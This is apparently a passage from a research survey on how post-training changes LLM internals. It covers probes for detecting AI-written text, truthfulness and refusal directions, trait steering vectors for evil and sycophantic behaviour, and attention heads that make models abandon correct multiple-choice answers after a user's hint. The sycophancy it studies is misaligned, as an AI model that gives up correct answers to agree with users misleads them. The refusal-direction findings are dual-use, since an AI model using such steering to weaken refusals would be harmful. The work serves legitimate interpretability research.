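The SFT data may explain why post-training would harm one judgment and repair another. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text.

To test this idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgments of who wrote a German news text, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the average $d'$ of three runs and the $d'$ of the official SFT model.

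| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels | Official SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but made its judgments of chats worse than chance, probably because different features distinguish AI writing in each genre. A probe trained on the base model's representations of the news texts also put the chats in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of −0.44. The fine-tuned model's scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences predicted the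 fine-tuned model's scores less well (0.32 and 0.43), so the model seems to have learned to use features that the base model already represented.

Probes trained before fine-tuning worked almost as well on the fine-tuned models when applied to the tokens of the texts. They did much worse at the last token of the prompt, even when the models were fine-tuned on random labels, which barely changed their answers. A probe's failure at that position therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed.

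The experiment shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain why the official SFT model got worse on newspaper and textbook passages, because the version with no added judgments did not reproduce that decline. That version trained on only about 2% of the official conversations and updated far fewer weights.

### Knowledge, truth and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied truth judgments in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". This maps the tokens and layers that affect the answer.

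For Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained models had correlations of 0.98 or higher on nearly every dataset. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't change where knowledge is stored. But they set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlation mainly shows that the same few tokens and layers stand out in both models, and the activations there could still encode the fact differently.

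One study patched activations between a base model and its post-trained version. Patching from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. The reverse patches could also fail because post-training changed the activations' scale or format in a way the base model's later layers can't process, so the failed patches are weaker evidence than the successful ones.

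The truthfulness direction, the difference between average activations on true and on false statements, was very similar before and after post-training. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also worked. The refusal direction, calculated the same way from harmful and harmless requests, changed. The base model's refusal direction had limited effect on the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's worked in the base model.

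A plausible explanation is that pretraining does little to teach a base model to refuse, so its direction reflects the topic of harmful requests rather than a decision to refuse them. But directions don't always transfer better from the fine-tuned model to the base model. For backtracking, the base model's direction worked in the distilled model, but neither model's direction worked in the base model.

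### Trait vectors from early in pretraining

A direction can still work even if training has turned it a long way. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, the model continued stories about a character who had the trait or its opposite. The difference between the average activations is the trait's vector $v$. They then added it to later models:

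$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of an activation in the steered model, so $c$ is the steering strength as a fraction of that length.

Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors still steered the models after SFT, DPO and RL. Their effect on the harmful traits fell mainly during DPO and only slightly more during RL. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets these traits and post-training only adjusts their strength.

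The vectors transferred, but that doesn't show the direction stayed the same. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, which is an angle of more than 70°. Adding an early vector still moves the activation along the later direction by 30% of the added vector's length, which may be enough to steer the model. Steering also gives little evidence about when a model shows the trait without steering. A sycophancy vector can make both Olmo 3 tracks more sycophantic even though they give in to users on different questions.

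### Attention heads that follow hints

In multiple-choice tests, a hint such as "I think the answer is B" often makes a model abandon a correct answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They reset the output of eight heads at the last token to its value without the hint. In three of five models, this restored 69% to 92% of the abandoned correct answers across four types of hint, while resetting random heads restored at most 8%.

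Post-training doesn't seem to have created these heads. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the heads' query and output weights in the post-trained model with those from the base model, the model followed hints about as often as before. The heads still received input from post-trained layers, so the difference between the two models may come from those layers.

Whether the base or the tuned model looks more sycophantic depends on the prompt format. In chat format, most base models rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. In plain text, tuning made four of the six models less likely to follow a hint. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, the Llama 3.1 8B base model followed hints in chat format at least as often as the full SFT model. Here SFT apparently extended an existing mechanism for following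 hints to the chat format.

RL then increased its effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, hints raised the probability of the wrong option more after RL than after DPO. Blank and colleagues found no such increase at Olmo 3's RL stage, but they counted only answers that switched, while the change in probability also includes shifts too small to switch an answer.

To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes in from earlier ones, between the DPO and RL checkpoints in six middle layers. This moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to hints. For example, if a hint raised the wrong option's probability by 20 points in the DPO model and 30 after RL, the increase would be about 26 or 27 points in the DPO model with the RL model's attention patterns.

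In the final controls, random sets of six layers moved less than 30% of the difference. These sets excluded a layer with an important head, because earlier random sets that included it had moved 63% to 74% of the difference in Tülu. The results are good causal evidence that RL changed how the model uses the hint, though they come from one pair of checkpoints in each family. The heads play only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple choice.

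### Which old probes and vectors to trust

A probe or steering vector from a base model can save a lot of effort if it still works after post-training. Its reliability depends on what it measures and where in the prompt it is used.

| Taken from the base model | Later training tested | Result | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship probe on the text's tokens (Laubrock) | full post-training; small LoRA-SFT runs | little loss | texts that the probe doesn't already sort perfectly |
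| Authorship probe on the last token (Laubrock) | the same | large loss in the upper layers | retrain it |
| Truthfulness direction (Du, Li and colleagues) | SFT; full post-training | still works | negated statements |
| Refusal direction (Du, Li and colleagues) | SFT; full post-training | limited effect | take a new one from the post-trained model |
| Trait vectors (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | SFT, DPO and RL in sequence | still steer | the dose, especially after DPO |

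A change of genre can hurt a probe more than post-training does. On the chats, moving a probe between a base model and its post-trained version lowered $d'$ by at most 0.16. Moving a probe from newspaper segments to chats within the same Gemma or Qwen model reversed its ordering. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore test it on the kind of text they will apply it to, even if the model hasn't changed.

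The simplest check is to label a few hundred new texts and compare the old probe with one trained on the new model at the same layer. Even if the old probe still works, the model's answers may not match its predictions, so the answers need a separate test, using several wordings of the prompt and the format people will use.

None of these four studies reports whether probes or vectors still work after RL alone. RL makes only small changes to weights and activations in other studies, which suggests that most would. Running the same probes on the RL-Zero checkpoints would test this and take little compute.
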